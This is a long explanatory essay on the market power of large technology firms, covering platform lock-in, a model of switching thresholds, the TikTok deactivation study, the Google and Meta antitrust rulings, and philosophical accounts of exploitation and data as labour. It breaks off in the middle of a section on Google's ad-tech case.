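# Concentrated Power in Large Technology Firms: Control of Platforms, Exploitation of Users and the Risk from Advanced AI

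## What power do large technology firms hold, and what would make it accountable?

A handful of technology firms run the services that billions of people use to talk, shop, read the news and look things up, and that other organisations use to store data and run software. The largest are Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp) and Microsoft. Critics from law, sociology and human rights work argue that neither competition nor law keeps these firms' power in check, and that the firms use it to exploit people who depend on them. Their criticism extends beyond monopoly, as in Amnesty International's *Breaking up with Big Tech* (2025), which accepts that some of the five firms' market positions are legal but objects that together the firms set the terms of online life for billions of people. Defenders reply that the firms grew large because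 they offer good services at low prices or for free. With the rise of artificial intelligence, the dispute has spread to the firms that build AI models and own the computers that run them.

### Platforms and how they earn money

Most of these firms operate platforms, which are services that connect different groups of users, such as readers and advertisers. Amazon's marketplace connects shoppers with independent sellers, and Apple's App Store connects phone owners with developers. The platform's owner sets the rules, including who may take part, what they pay and whose offers appear first.

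A platform's owner need not charge everyone who uses it. Search engines and social networks mostly charge advertisers and are free to the public. Marketplaces charge sellers, and Khan (2016), in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, reported that Amazon took between 6% and 50% of its sellers' sales. Cloud services, which rent out computing capacity, charge the organisations that use them, and streaming services rely largely on subscriptions. Charging one group more than another makes sense because of network effects, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Sellers and shoppers attract each other, so an owner may do best by charging one group little and making its money from the other. If enough people use a platform, its owner becomes a gatekeeper, a firm that others must go through to reach their customers or audience. "Gatekeeper" is also a legal category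 in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on such firms.

Competition authorities have traditionally begun with market share, the percentage of a market's sales that one firm makes. For platforms, this figure can overstate or understate a firm's power. Economists define a market by asking whether customers would go elsewhere if the price rose a little, but a free service has no price to raise. In a chapter of Rolnik's *Digital Platforms and Concentration*, a volume from a 2018 conference, the economist Justus Haucap argues that Google's share of "general search" could overstate its hold on any particular search, since someone who wants a book may search on Amazon and someone who wants a hotel may search on Booking. He faults the European Commission for counting price-comparison sites, but not Amazon and eBay, as Google Shopping's competitors without studying what shoppers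 do.

Market share can also understate a firm's power because it covers one market at a time. Google handles about 90% of searches in Europe, but *Reframing platform power* (van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell, 2019) gives equal weight to the fact that Google also runs the advertising systems many of the same small businesses rely on, and can combine the data from both. German lawmakers have tried to account for this. Since 2017, the country's competition law has directed authorities to consider network effects, switching costs, economies of scale, access to data and pressure from innovation alongside market share. A later provision covers firms of "paramount significance for competition across markets". Germany's competition authority gave Amazon that label in July 2022, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld it in April 2024 (PPC Land, *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third party seller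 prices on marketplace*). Haucap reasonably worries that most of the 2017 factors are hard to measure, which gives officials more discretion and firms less certainty.

### Three kinds of control

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out its will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. By this definition, a firm can hold power that it seldom uses, because what matters is whether it would prevail. That power can come from any source, such as a contract, a ranking formula or a warehouse full of chips. In Rolnik's volume, Khan gives the example of Amazon's negotiations with book publishers, during which Amazon disabled the buttons customers used to buy their books. The publishers had few other ways to reach those customers. Power in Weber's sense is not necessarily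 wrongful, since a marketplace that removes a fraudster also gets its way despite resistance.

Large technology firms hold three kinds of power. One is control over what people see, which firms exercise through search rankings and through feed algorithms, which select and order the posts each user sees.

Large technology firms also control what people may say on their platforms through content moderation, deciding which posts and accounts to allow, remove, label or restrict. In the summer of 2018, Apple, Google and Facebook each removed material by Infowars, the outlet of the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, and other services soon followed. Van Dijck and colleagues see no sign that anyone orchestrated the removals, yet together the firms were able to cut Jones off from most of the large online outlets within weeks, whether or not he deserved it.

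The last is control over the computers that others need. Organisations rent storage and processing from a few cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and AI developers need compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. This control is the least visible to the public, since an online shop's customers may never learn whose machines it runs on. It can also give providers information about the businesses that rent from them. Khan cites press reports that Amazon watched which start-ups were using more of its cloud and drew on this to decide where to invest.

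### The accountability test

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A platform's users often have no such forum. Shareholders could be one, but founders control the votes at some firms, and shareholders' interests differ from users' interests.

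This idea of accountability needs a small extension for private firms, because a customer, unlike most citizens, may be able to leave. A decision is accountable if those affected can learn of it, contest it, have it reviewed by someone independent, or leave. People cannot contest a decision they have not heard of, and a review by the firm itself is not independent. Someone who can leave without losing much may not need the other protections.

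Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, proposes a similar test, in which the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service matters for economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and effective review is missing. The first condition matters because a hobby forum may ban members without explanation and do little harm.

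### A seller loses an account

Until 2019, a small German business that sold mainly through Amazon had almost no recourse if Amazon suspended its account. The German competition authority, which had opened proceedings after many sellers complained, reported that Amazon's terms gave the company an unlimited right to block or close accounts immediately, without justification. The terms also allowed sellers to sue only in Luxembourg and barred them from speaking publicly about their dealings with Amazon without its written consent (Bundeskartellamt, 2019). In 2018, more than 300,000 independent sellers were active on amazon.de, and Amazon blocked over 250,000 seller accounts permanently and another 30,000 temporarily.

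Amazon named fraud as the main reason, along with counterfeits and intellectual property violations. That is plausible, since swindlers open accounts in bulk, but the totals cannot be used to tell how many honest sellers Amazon caught by mistake. The old terms gave honest sellers no dependable way to show that Amazon had made a mistake.

Amazon changed its terms worldwide to end the proceedings. The new terms required it to give 30 days' notice before an ordinary termination and to state its reasons when it blocked an account. They also let sellers go to courts in their own countries in some circumstances. The EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation made giving reasons a general duty for online marketplaces and app stores. In principle, then, sellers can learn of a decision and contest it.

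Platforms still fall short in practice. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the German regulator that enforces this law, reports that products often disappear from a platform's listings with no reasons given, and that complaints through the platform's internal system often fail. It also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on content moderation and users' rights, and received more than 2,000 complaints under that act in 2025. Most concerned inadequate reasons for restrictions and moderation decisions or awkward systems for reporting illegal content, according to its activity report. In July 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur made a preliminary finding that eBay had not fully met its duty to give users clear and precise reasons for measures such as locking an account. eBay may still respond to the finding.

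Independent review has become easier to get. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, a user who has already tried Amazon's own complaints procedure can challenge a suspension before a certified outside body. The Italian ADR Center, one such body, examines these cases free of charge, according to its *Amazon Services Europe* page. The act gives these bodies no power to bind the platform. A court can bind it, but suing a firm that brings in most of one's customers takes courage. A European Commission study that Khan quotes in Rolnik's volume found that many businesses avoid any conflict with large platforms for fear of the consequences. Germany has partly addressed this fear by allowing the BVOH, an association of online retailers, to sue in its own name since March 2026 without revealing which seller complained.

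The European Commission has proposed repealing the Platform-to-Business Regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that lawmakers would first have to amend the Digital Markets Act, because it takes some of its definitions, including that of a search engine, from the regulation.

The kitchenware seller's remaining option is to leave Amazon. It can open a web shop or list on eBay within days, but it would lose its customer ratings and its access to the shoppers who begin every search on Amazon. Economists call this lock-in, which occurs when users stay with a service they would leave if they had less to lose.

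### From the curse of bigness to artificial intelligence

People suspected that large private firms were a political danger long before the internet. The most famous American to argue this was Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who joined the Supreme Court in 1916. Rosen (2016) stresses in *The curse of bigness* that Brandeis distrusted big government as much as big banks and saw both as threats to liberty and democracy. On this view, a giant firm can be a problem even if its prices are low.

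American competition law moved the other way in the 1970s and 1980s. Courts, influenced by economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, came to judge a firm's conduct by "consumer welfare", which in practice meant its short-term effect on prices and output. Khan, then a law student at Yale and later head of the US Federal Trade Commission, criticized this standard using Amazon as her example. She made two arguments that Amazon was dangerous even though it looked like a model company when judged by its prices.

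The first strand concerns selling below cost. Courts thought the tactic irrational, because a firm that drives out rivals at a loss must later raise prices to recover the money, which will attract new rivals. Khan answered that investors reward platforms for growth and will fund losses for years, and that network effects and data make a platform's lead hard for rivals to overcome. The other strand concerns Amazon, which both runs its marketplace and sells on it. One merchant was selling up to 100 stuffed "Pillow Pets" a day, but sales fell to 20 a day after Amazon began to offer the same product at the same price in a more prominent spot. Khan proposed either returning to stricter competition rules or treating dominant platforms somewhat like railways, with a duty to serve everyone fairly.

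The structure of Amazon's business makes the conflict of interest plain. It was less clear how often Amazon abused it, because Khan relied largely on press reports and acknowledged that information about the marketplace was scarce. Her article nevertheless revived Brandeis's cause. The New Republic's *The Threat Monopolies Pose to Democracy* describes a "neo-Brandeisian" school that wants competition law to protect democracy as well as shoppers. It also reports that Joshua Wright, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, called the school "hipster antitrust" and thought abandoning the consumer standard would be dangerous.

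Khan was mainly concerned with harm to sellers and rivals, while Shoshana Zuboff, of Harvard Business School, was concerned with the people who use free services. In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) gave the name "surveillance capitalism" to a form of business that aims to predict and modify human behaviour to earn revenue and control markets. Such a firm records what people do, analyses the records, tailors what each person sees and runs constant experiments to find out what works. "Big Other" is Zuboff's term for the resulting power, which people can hardly contest because they cannot see how it operates. Much of the article is a close reading of two papers by Google's chief economist, Hal Varian. The papers are decent evidence of what Google was trying to do, but weaker evidence that the attempts to modify behaviour succeed.

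Van Dijck and colleagues, three Dutch media scholars, tried to bring these complaints together. They asked regulators to look beyond the consumer to the citizen, beyond the single company to the whole system of connected platforms, and beyond markets to infrastructure. When a school adopts Google's laptops and teaching software, for example, the pupils pay nothing and have no say in the choice. A law that protects customers from high prices therefore does little for them, even though their schoolwork passes through a private firm's systems. In earlier work, the same scholars had counted about seventy services that other services depend on, from app stores to payment and login systems.

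With AI, the argument about these firms' power now extends to their control of compute. Marciniak describes a loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue buys more compute. Universities without comparable machines struggle to check what the firms say about their own systems. Customers with a wide choice of models can still depend on the same supplier, because several of the models may run on the same cloud or the same make of chip. Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for the way a provider's terms of service determine which uses of a model are allowed and who loses access, much as public rules would. The paper is a review that describes these mechanisms but does not measure their size. Other writers go further and fear extreme power concentration, in which a small group could disempower most people in a way nobody could contest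 or reverse.

### The case for large firms

Defenders of large firms think this tradition wrongly treats business success as a threat. ITIF (2017), a Washington think tank on technology policy, cites the historian Thomas McCraw's judgement that Brandeis believed a business could become big only by illegitimate means. The defenders think firms mostly become big by being more efficient, so breaking them up would hurt workers and consumers. They also dispute the tradition's claim to be democratic. ITIF (2022) argues that the chain-store laws Brandeis championed shielded small-town elites from competition, often in the regions most hostile to laws protecting African Americans.

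The argument from efficiency is stronger for platforms. A platform costs a great deal to start, but each extra transaction costs very little. Platforms also have network effects, which factories lack, so a single platform where everyone meets can serve users better than five that split them up. Haucap adds that platforms have often brought competition to stagnant industries, as Uber did to taxis and Airbnb to short stays, and that some who call for regulation simply want to get rid of a rival. Users pay nothing for search or social networking, and the data they supply is not used up when a firm uses it. Even Khan acknowledged that Amazon had brought consumers enormous benefits.

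Little of this conflicts with asking a firm to give reasons. Amazon accepted the German authority's terms in 2019 and stayed as large as before. The main disagreement is over how easily users can leave. If they can easily go elsewhere, or use several services at once, a firm that treats them badly will lose them, and formal rights of appeal add cost for little gain. Khan argues that for most businesses the alternatives bring in a little extra trade but cannot replace the main platform, and that challengers tend to be bought by another giant, as the online retailer Jet.com was by Walmart. Haucap's own examples suggest that both can be right about different services. Changing search engine or travel site is easy, but leaving a social network is hard unless one's friends leave too.

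## Why do users stay when a platform treats them worse?

People may stay on a platform that has become worse because their friends or customers are there, because moving would take time and mean losing data, or because the service came preselected on their phone and they never thought about changing it. Economists call these causes network effects, switching costs and defaults. The distinction matters because a rival that overcomes one may still be held back by another.

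### Network effects, switching costs and defaults

Network effects can be direct or indirect. The telephone, which the economist Jeffrey Rohlfs analysed in 1974, has a direct effect, because each owner gains from every other person they can call. *Mechanisms of intermediary platforms* (Kölbel and Kunz, 2020) contrasts this with the indirect effect between groups such as a marketplace's buyers and sellers, and gives eBay as an example. After 16 years, eBay still had mostly its original features, and people valued it mainly for the number of others trading there.

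An early lead tends to grow, and beyond a certain size people join a platform because they expect to find everyone else there. A rival starts with no users, so even a better product offers its first users less than the established platform does.

A switching cost is the money, time, data or contacts a user loses by moving to another service. Someone who changes photo services, for example, has to transfer an archive and learn new menus. Losing contacts is unusual among switching costs because the loss disappears if the contacts move too.

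A default is the option that applies if the user does nothing. It can keep people on a platform even when leaving is easy, because some do not know they have a choice and others do not think the choice is worth a minute of their time.

### A small model of lock-in

Suppose each user of a service gets a benefit q from its quality, which covers everything that does not depend on who else uses it, such as speed, design and freedom from ads. The user also gets a benefit of b times the share of their contacts who use the service. Leaving reduces the user's total benefit by s, which covers every drawback of leaving except the lost contacts. Everyone uses an incumbent service with quality q₀, and a rival with quality q₁ has no users yet.

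A user who stays gets q₀ + b, since all their contacts are there. A user who moves alone gets q₁ − s. Moving alone is therefore worthwhile only if

q₁ − q₀ > b + s.

If everyone moves together, each user gets q₁ + b − s. The contacts are worth the same in both places, so b cancels out, and the move is worthwhile if

q₁ − q₀ > s.

If b = 50, s = 5 and a rival has quality 20, all users would gain by moving together once the incumbent's quality falls below 15, but nobody leaves alone until it falls below −35. Negative quality means that the service would be worse than nothing without the contacts, perhaps because it is full of ads and scams. If the incumbent's quality is 0, each user gets 50 by staying, 65 if everyone moves and 15 by moving alone, so everyone stays even though each user would be better off by 15 if they all moved.

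The distance between the two thresholds is 50, which equals b. Switching costs lower both thresholds but do not affect the distance between them. If a law made moving data to a rival effortless, s would fall to zero and the thresholds would rise only to 20 and −30. Interoperability, which would let users of the two services reach each other, would affect b instead.

Lock-in of this kind can also break suddenly. If a share x of a user's contacts has moved, the user follows once q₁ − q₀ exceeds b(1 − 2x) + s. With the incumbent's quality at 0, the user leaves when 35% of their contacts have gone. So a group of friends who talk mainly to one another can leave together, while a person with scattered acquaintances has to wait for many separate groups to move.

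### Platform decay as a claim about the gap

The Canadian writer Cory Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" to describe how he thinks platforms decline. In his account, a platform's owner first treats users well, often at a loss, until they depend on the platform. The owner then makes the service worse for users to benefit business customers such as advertisers and sellers. When those customers depend on it too, the owner takes most of the value from both groups, and the platform may eventually fail.

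In the model's terms, Doctorow claims that owners find the gap between 15 and −35 and use it. An owner can fill the service with ads, sell the top places in search results and cut customer support without losing any users, as long as quality stays above −35. Sellers and advertisers have to follow the users, so the owner can then raise their fees too. Nobody at the firm needs to plan this, because a manager who tests one small change at a time will find that each extra ad brings in money and drives almost nobody away. Doctorow does not think the decline is inevitable. He argues that four things once held firms back but have since weakened: competition, regulation, users' ability to modify or escape a product, and workers' refusal to spoil it.

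The model explains how an owner could let quality fall, but it does not show that owners do. An owner may keep quality high out of fear of a future rival, or because people spend more hours on a better service and so see more ads. The number of users cannot show whether quality is falling, because inside the gap it stays the same either way. A better test is to ask users what it would be worth to them if everybody left at once.

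### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues put this question to American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, published in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025. The four authors explain the study's steps and published figures in a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

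The researchers first asked more than 1,000 students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They told the students that they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it to some of those whose answers implied they would accept. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, since exaggerating could only make them miss an offer they would have wanted.

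The researchers then repeated the question, but said they would also ask all the other participants at the student's university to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participants at the university, including themselves, to deactivate. The average answers from users of each app were as follows.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
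|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when the others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Payment needed for everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 |

The minus signs mean that the average user would pay to have the app switched off for everyone. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for this. Non-users disliked the apps more, and including them raised the average amount people would pay to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

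The simple model cannot produce this change of sign, because it assigns zero to a person who uses no service, however many others are online. In that model, anyone who chooses to use an app would be sorry to see it go. The students' answers make sense only if being off the app becomes worse as more people use it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a negative externality on nonusers, popularly known as the fear of missing out. Among users who wished the app did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave that fear as their main reason for staying. The difference in dollar value between leaving alone and leaving together, $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram, roughly measures how much worse off a user is for being left out.

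The middle row of the table gives reason to doubt that users will organise their own exit. Even when the researchers were going to ask the other students to leave, the average TikTok user wanted $39 to go. Some students who would welcome a shutdown would apparently be tempted to stay while others left, although they may also have assumed that many of the others would refuse.

College students use these apps heavily and live among other users, so the results may not apply to older adults or children. "Everyone" meant the participants at one university, and their friends elsewhere would have stayed online. Four weeks without an app is also different from a world in which it never existed.

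The method also has limits. Students responded to lists of prices, and the researchers took the midpoint of the range in which each student's answer changed, according to the study's public trial registry entry, Bursztyn's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). A lottery then picked individuals to deactivate their accounts, so the answers about leaving alone concerned a choice students might actually face. A shutdown across a university is harder to imagine and to price. The planned sample was 1,000 for TikTok but only about 250 for Instagram, which is one reason not to rely on an average as small as $6.

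When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, far below the 60% who put a negative value on it. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher of the two figures, 57%. By either measure, at least a large minority of these students seem trapped, but whether they are a majority depends on the question. As a check, the researchers asked the same question about map apps, and only 5% wanted a world without them. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages people to take time away from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the finding.

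The experiment is good evidence of lock-in, but it provides little evidence of decay, because students could feel trapped by an app that had never become worse.

### Google's paid defaults

For search engines, b is close to zero because a person's results do not depend on whether their friends use the same engine. Switching also takes only a few taps. The model therefore implies that users would leave Google as soon as a rival was slightly better. Yet Google paid US$26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on smartphones and browsers, the South China Morning Post reported.

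Google secured its position through several kinds of contract. Phone makers that wanted its app store on their devices also had to preinstall Google Search and the Chrome browser, which uses Google Search by default. Google also shared its search ad revenue with phone makers and wireless carriers in return for preinstallation. Some of these deals barred the companies from preinstalling or promoting other general search engines, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

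In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024) that Google's agreements to be the default search engine were illegal. Google had about 90% of the search market and 95% on smartphones. Mehta granted that default distribution did not fully explain Google's success, but called it a "largely unseen advantage" over rivals, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *Google has a monopoly over the online search market, US court rules*. He found that the agreements "foreclose a substantial portion of the general search services market", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024). The court later summarized its finding in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), saying that Google had used exclusive distribution agreements to maintain monopolies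 in general search and in the text ads that appear beside the results.

According to PC Gamer, an expert for the plaintiffs calculated that half of all US searches went through the defaults these contracts covered, and Google did not dispute the figure. Many of those people would have picked Google anyway, so the figure does not show how many searches Google gained from the contracts. Google argued that its rivals were not as good, which may be true but does not explain the payments. A firm has little reason to spend $26 billion on a default position, or on keeping a rival out of one, unless it expects many users to stay with whatever they are given.

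Users of a default service would lose very little by leaving, unlike the students, who were locked in. The default first harms rivals, who cannot easily reach the people who might have liked their product. It harms users only later, if the service gets worse because it has no serious rival. The court chose remedies in September 2025, and both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

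### How TikTok got in

Defenders of large platforms think this exaggerates how secure the firms are, because people use more than one service at a time, which the model leaves out. Someone who installs a second app keeps all their contacts on the first, so trying a rival takes only a little time and storage.

A new platform can also offer something that people enjoy even if none of their friends use it, as TikTok did. Its main feed shows videos by strangers, which an algorithm selects by predicting what each viewer will want to watch next. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, and by early 2025 more than 170 million Americans were using it each month.

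In the most important American case against a social network, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in December 2020. It claimed that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking" (apps for keeping up with friends and family) and had protected it by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025 because of TikTok's rise. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) gives his reasoning.

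Boasberg first held that the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist now, regardless of whether it had been one in 2012 or 2020, because the statute the FTC sued under lets a court stop a firm that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

Boasberg next had to decide which apps Meta competes with. Since free apps have no price to raise, he asked whether a single owner of a group of apps would profit from making them about 5% worse. If so many people would respond by spending their time on TikTok that the change would be unprofitable, TikTok belongs in the same market.

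He had no direct measure of this, so he relied on what people did when an app became costly or unavailable. He gave most weight to an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, and those people cut their use by about two-thirds. To find out which apps they treated as substitutes, List compared each app's share of the freed time with its share of the person's time beforehand. For people who cut back on Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat, and no other app stood out.

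When people lost access to TikTok, they used Meta's platforms more. India banned TikTok in 2020, and nine months later Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. In a weighted average of other countries, built to match India's usage before the ban, Facebook time had not changed and Instagram time had risen by about 25%. When TikTok went offline in the United States for half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram at least 58% more than on earlier weekends.

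The apps had also come to resemble one another. Only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, went to content from friends. They spent most of the rest watching videos recommended by an algorithm, much as on TikTok. In a market that included TikTok and YouTube, Meta's share of users' time was about 30%. Without YouTube, it was 54% and falling. Judge Boasberg noted that the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power in a firm with less than 75% of its market.

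The FTC objected that a monopolist's customers may look ready to leave because the monopolist already treats them almost as badly as they will tolerate. Judge Boasberg replied that the FTC's main complaint was too many ads, and that ads hardly affect how much people use the apps. When Facebook removed all ads for a small group of users, they spent only 7% more time on the platform.

### Did Meta's apps get worse?

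The FTC also made an argument close to Doctorow's, that Meta had let its apps deteriorate because users had nowhere else to go. It pointed to more ads, falling satisfaction scores and fewer posts from friends. Boasberg rejected all three points. He found that ads had become more relevant as their number grew, that satisfaction scores mostly followed news coverage of the company, and that friends' posts had declined largely because people were posting less. When Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, neither group changed how much time it spent there. Instagram users who had Reels, its short videos, spent almost 50% more time on the app than users Meta had withheld them from.

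Boasberg found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago, which seriously weakens the claim that the apps have simply got worse. But he left open whether they are worse than they would be with more competition, which is the comparison that matters in the model. An incumbent's product can improve every year and still fall further behind what users could have had with more competition.

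Much of Boasberg's evidence also treats time spent as a sign of what people want. The student experiment gives a reason for caution, because many students who used TikTok regularly would have paid for it to disappear. One finding in the case fits the idea that owners exploit the gap, at least mildly. Meta adjusts the number of ads for each person, showing more to those it expects to put up with them. Boasberg accepted that this was mostly true but compared it to a cinema's student discounts, which don't prove a monopoly.

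The ruling and the experiment conflict less than they seem to because they concern different decisions. Boasberg asked whether people would use Meta's apps less, and said that whether they would quit altogether did not matter. A student who moves an hour a day from Instagram to TikTok puts pressure on Meta, which spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 to win such hours back. But the same student may be unable to give up either app. Competition for people's time should therefore discourage a platform from becoming dull or cluttered, but it does less to help someone who objects to its privacy policy or has lost an account. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that splitting social media among more companies would free the people who feel trapped.

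The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal (Bloomberg Government, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). Its main argument is that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the suit began (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). Meta answered in August that posts from friends are now a small fraction of what its users see (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The case was still before the appeals court in October, when the FTC again urged it to reinstate the suit (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). The date could change the result, since Boasberg conceded that apps for keeping up with friends may have been a separate market in 2020.

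## Do large platforms exploit their users?

People who cannot easily leave a platform are in a weak position, and a firm exploits them if it takes unfair advantage of that weakness. Most philosophers who write about exploitation think one party can wrong another through a deal that benefits both. They therefore do not think a platform is cleared of exploitation just because its users chose to join, pay nothing and, in many cases, enjoy the service. They disagree about what makes such a deal wrong, and so about what a critic of free services has to prove.

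### Unfair terms and domination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both sides gain, since the hiker would rather pay than die. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, 99.9% of the gain goes to the hiker, so the exploitation cannot be explained by the seller taking too large a share. A transaction can therefore be exploitative even when the weaker party benefits greatly, so the benefits people get from a search engine do not settle whether it exploits them.

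The philosopher Alan Wertheimer looked instead at the price, arguing in *Exploitation* (1996) that a fair price is what something would fetch in a competitive market where neither side takes advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. John Locke similarly argued in the seventeenth century that a merchant acts unjustly if he charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100.

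Users of a free service see ads and give up data in exchange for using it. On Wertheimer's view, a critic who calls this exploitation has to show that these terms are worse than well-informed users would get if several firms competed for them. Even a price of zero might be too high. Microsoft gives people reward points for searching with Bing, which suggests that a firm short of users will sometimes pay to attract them.

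Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, thinks exploitation is a form of domination in which one party gets another to act for reasons that depend on its power over them, and profits from it. His example is someone who finds a person in a pit and could easily help, but demands a million euros or a lifetime of cheap labour. Doctors have power over patients too, but a good doctor helps patients act for the sake of their health. On this view, exploitation does not depend on the price, so an offer at a fair price can still be exploitative if it leaves the other party under the seller's power.

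On this view, a critic has to show that users accept a firm's terms because of its power over them and that the firm gains as a result, but does not have to work out what a competitive market would offer. Lock-in is some evidence of such power, but it is not enough on its own. The students who would have paid to be rid of TikTok stayed partly because other students did, and nobody at TikTok had threatened them. The charge of exploitation fits better when a firm imposes new terms on people who would lose their contacts or customers by refusing.

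Each view faces counterexamples. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues against Vrousalis that a sandwich seller who profits from a customer's hunger does nothing wrong if the price is fair. Vrousalis argues against Wertheimer that a perfectly competitive market can contain exploitation. He imagines a society with many women and few men, in which the women work long hours raising babies while the men work little and earn high salaries. Vrousalis's objection matters for platforms because competing firms might all track their users, and the normal market terms for a free service would then include tracking.

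Defenders of platforms can also appeal to the non-worseness claim, which implies that because Meta has no duty to run Facebook, offering it can't be morally worse than offering nothing if users agree and benefit. Most philosophers who work on exploitation doubt this claim, and it applies only if the deal doesn't harm outsiders. Social media may not meet that condition, since Bursztyn and colleagues found that an app can make life worse for people who don't use it.

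Users' agreement may also be worth little, since few of them read the terms. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve (2022), in *What makes personal data processing by social networking services permissible?*, argue that trading data for services is justified if it gives people a sufficiently valuable opportunity, rather than by their consent. The opportunity's value must be judged for users with different abilities to make decisions and for third parties. By that standard, the same app could be acceptable for most adults but not for a 12-year-old.

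None of these tests requires the firm to be large, and ten small firms funded by advertising might do many of the same things. Competition can correct a harm that users notice, object to and can avoid by switching. It is much less effective against data collection that users cannot see or losses that fall on other people, and it may worsen harms that arise because firms compete for attention.

### Is users' data unpaid labour?

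Karl Marx thought that capitalists exploited workers by paying them for only part of their working day. If a worker's wages are worth six hours of labour and the worker puts in twelve, the other six are unpaid. Some critics think people who post, search and scroll are in a similar position, since they produce data that firms turn into revenue. Marx's argument relied on the theory that labour is the source of all economic value, a theory economists have largely abandoned.

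In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue, without relying on Marxist theory, that firms treat data as capital the firms created by observing willing people. This approach ignores users' role in producing the data, gives them little reason to supply better data and distributes the gains unequally. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues blame this partly on "data monopsonists", buyers so dominant that sellers have few others to turn to. Competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" could give users more bargaining power.

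Tae Wan Kim and Nicholas Vincent have defended the idea more recently. According to Miller's *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, they argue that technology companies treat human data like horse manure, a by-product that belongs to whoever picks it up.

Much of the resistance to the idea that users work for platforms comes from the feeling that browsing isn't work. *Is Data Labor?* traces this feeling to the everyday belief that work is important and takes effort, and so deserves pay and some respect. Few people would say that a professor who searches Google while working for a university is also working for Google.

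The paper nevertheless finds a good reason to regulate data somewhat like labour. Labour law exists largely because one worker who quits usually loses more than the employer does. A person who refuses to supply data is even weaker, because the platform loses almost nothing. Unions and strikes gave workers a way round this problem, and organisations that bargain over data for many users at once might do the same.

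This argument shows that users have little bargaining power, but not that they are underpaid, because they receive a service in return. The sums are also modest for each person. Meta took in about $164 billion in 2024 and had more than three billion daily users, so even if it had paid them all its revenue, the average user would have received about $50 for the year. Users in rich countries would have a claim to more, since advertisers pay more to reach them.

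Tim Hwang, a former Google employee, argues in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that targeted advertising works much less well than its sellers claim. If he is right, advertisers are overpaying, and the public gets free services at their expense. But some advertisers are small businesses that depend on the same platforms, and a court has found that one of those platforms overcharged its business customers.

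### What Google charged for selling ads

In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets in the technology behind website advertising. When someone opens a news page, software called an ad server selects an ad for each space, often through an auction among advertisers on an ad exchange. Google owns the leading ad server for publishers and the leading exchange, AdX. Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied the two together, so publishers who wanted live bids from AdX had to use Google's ad server.

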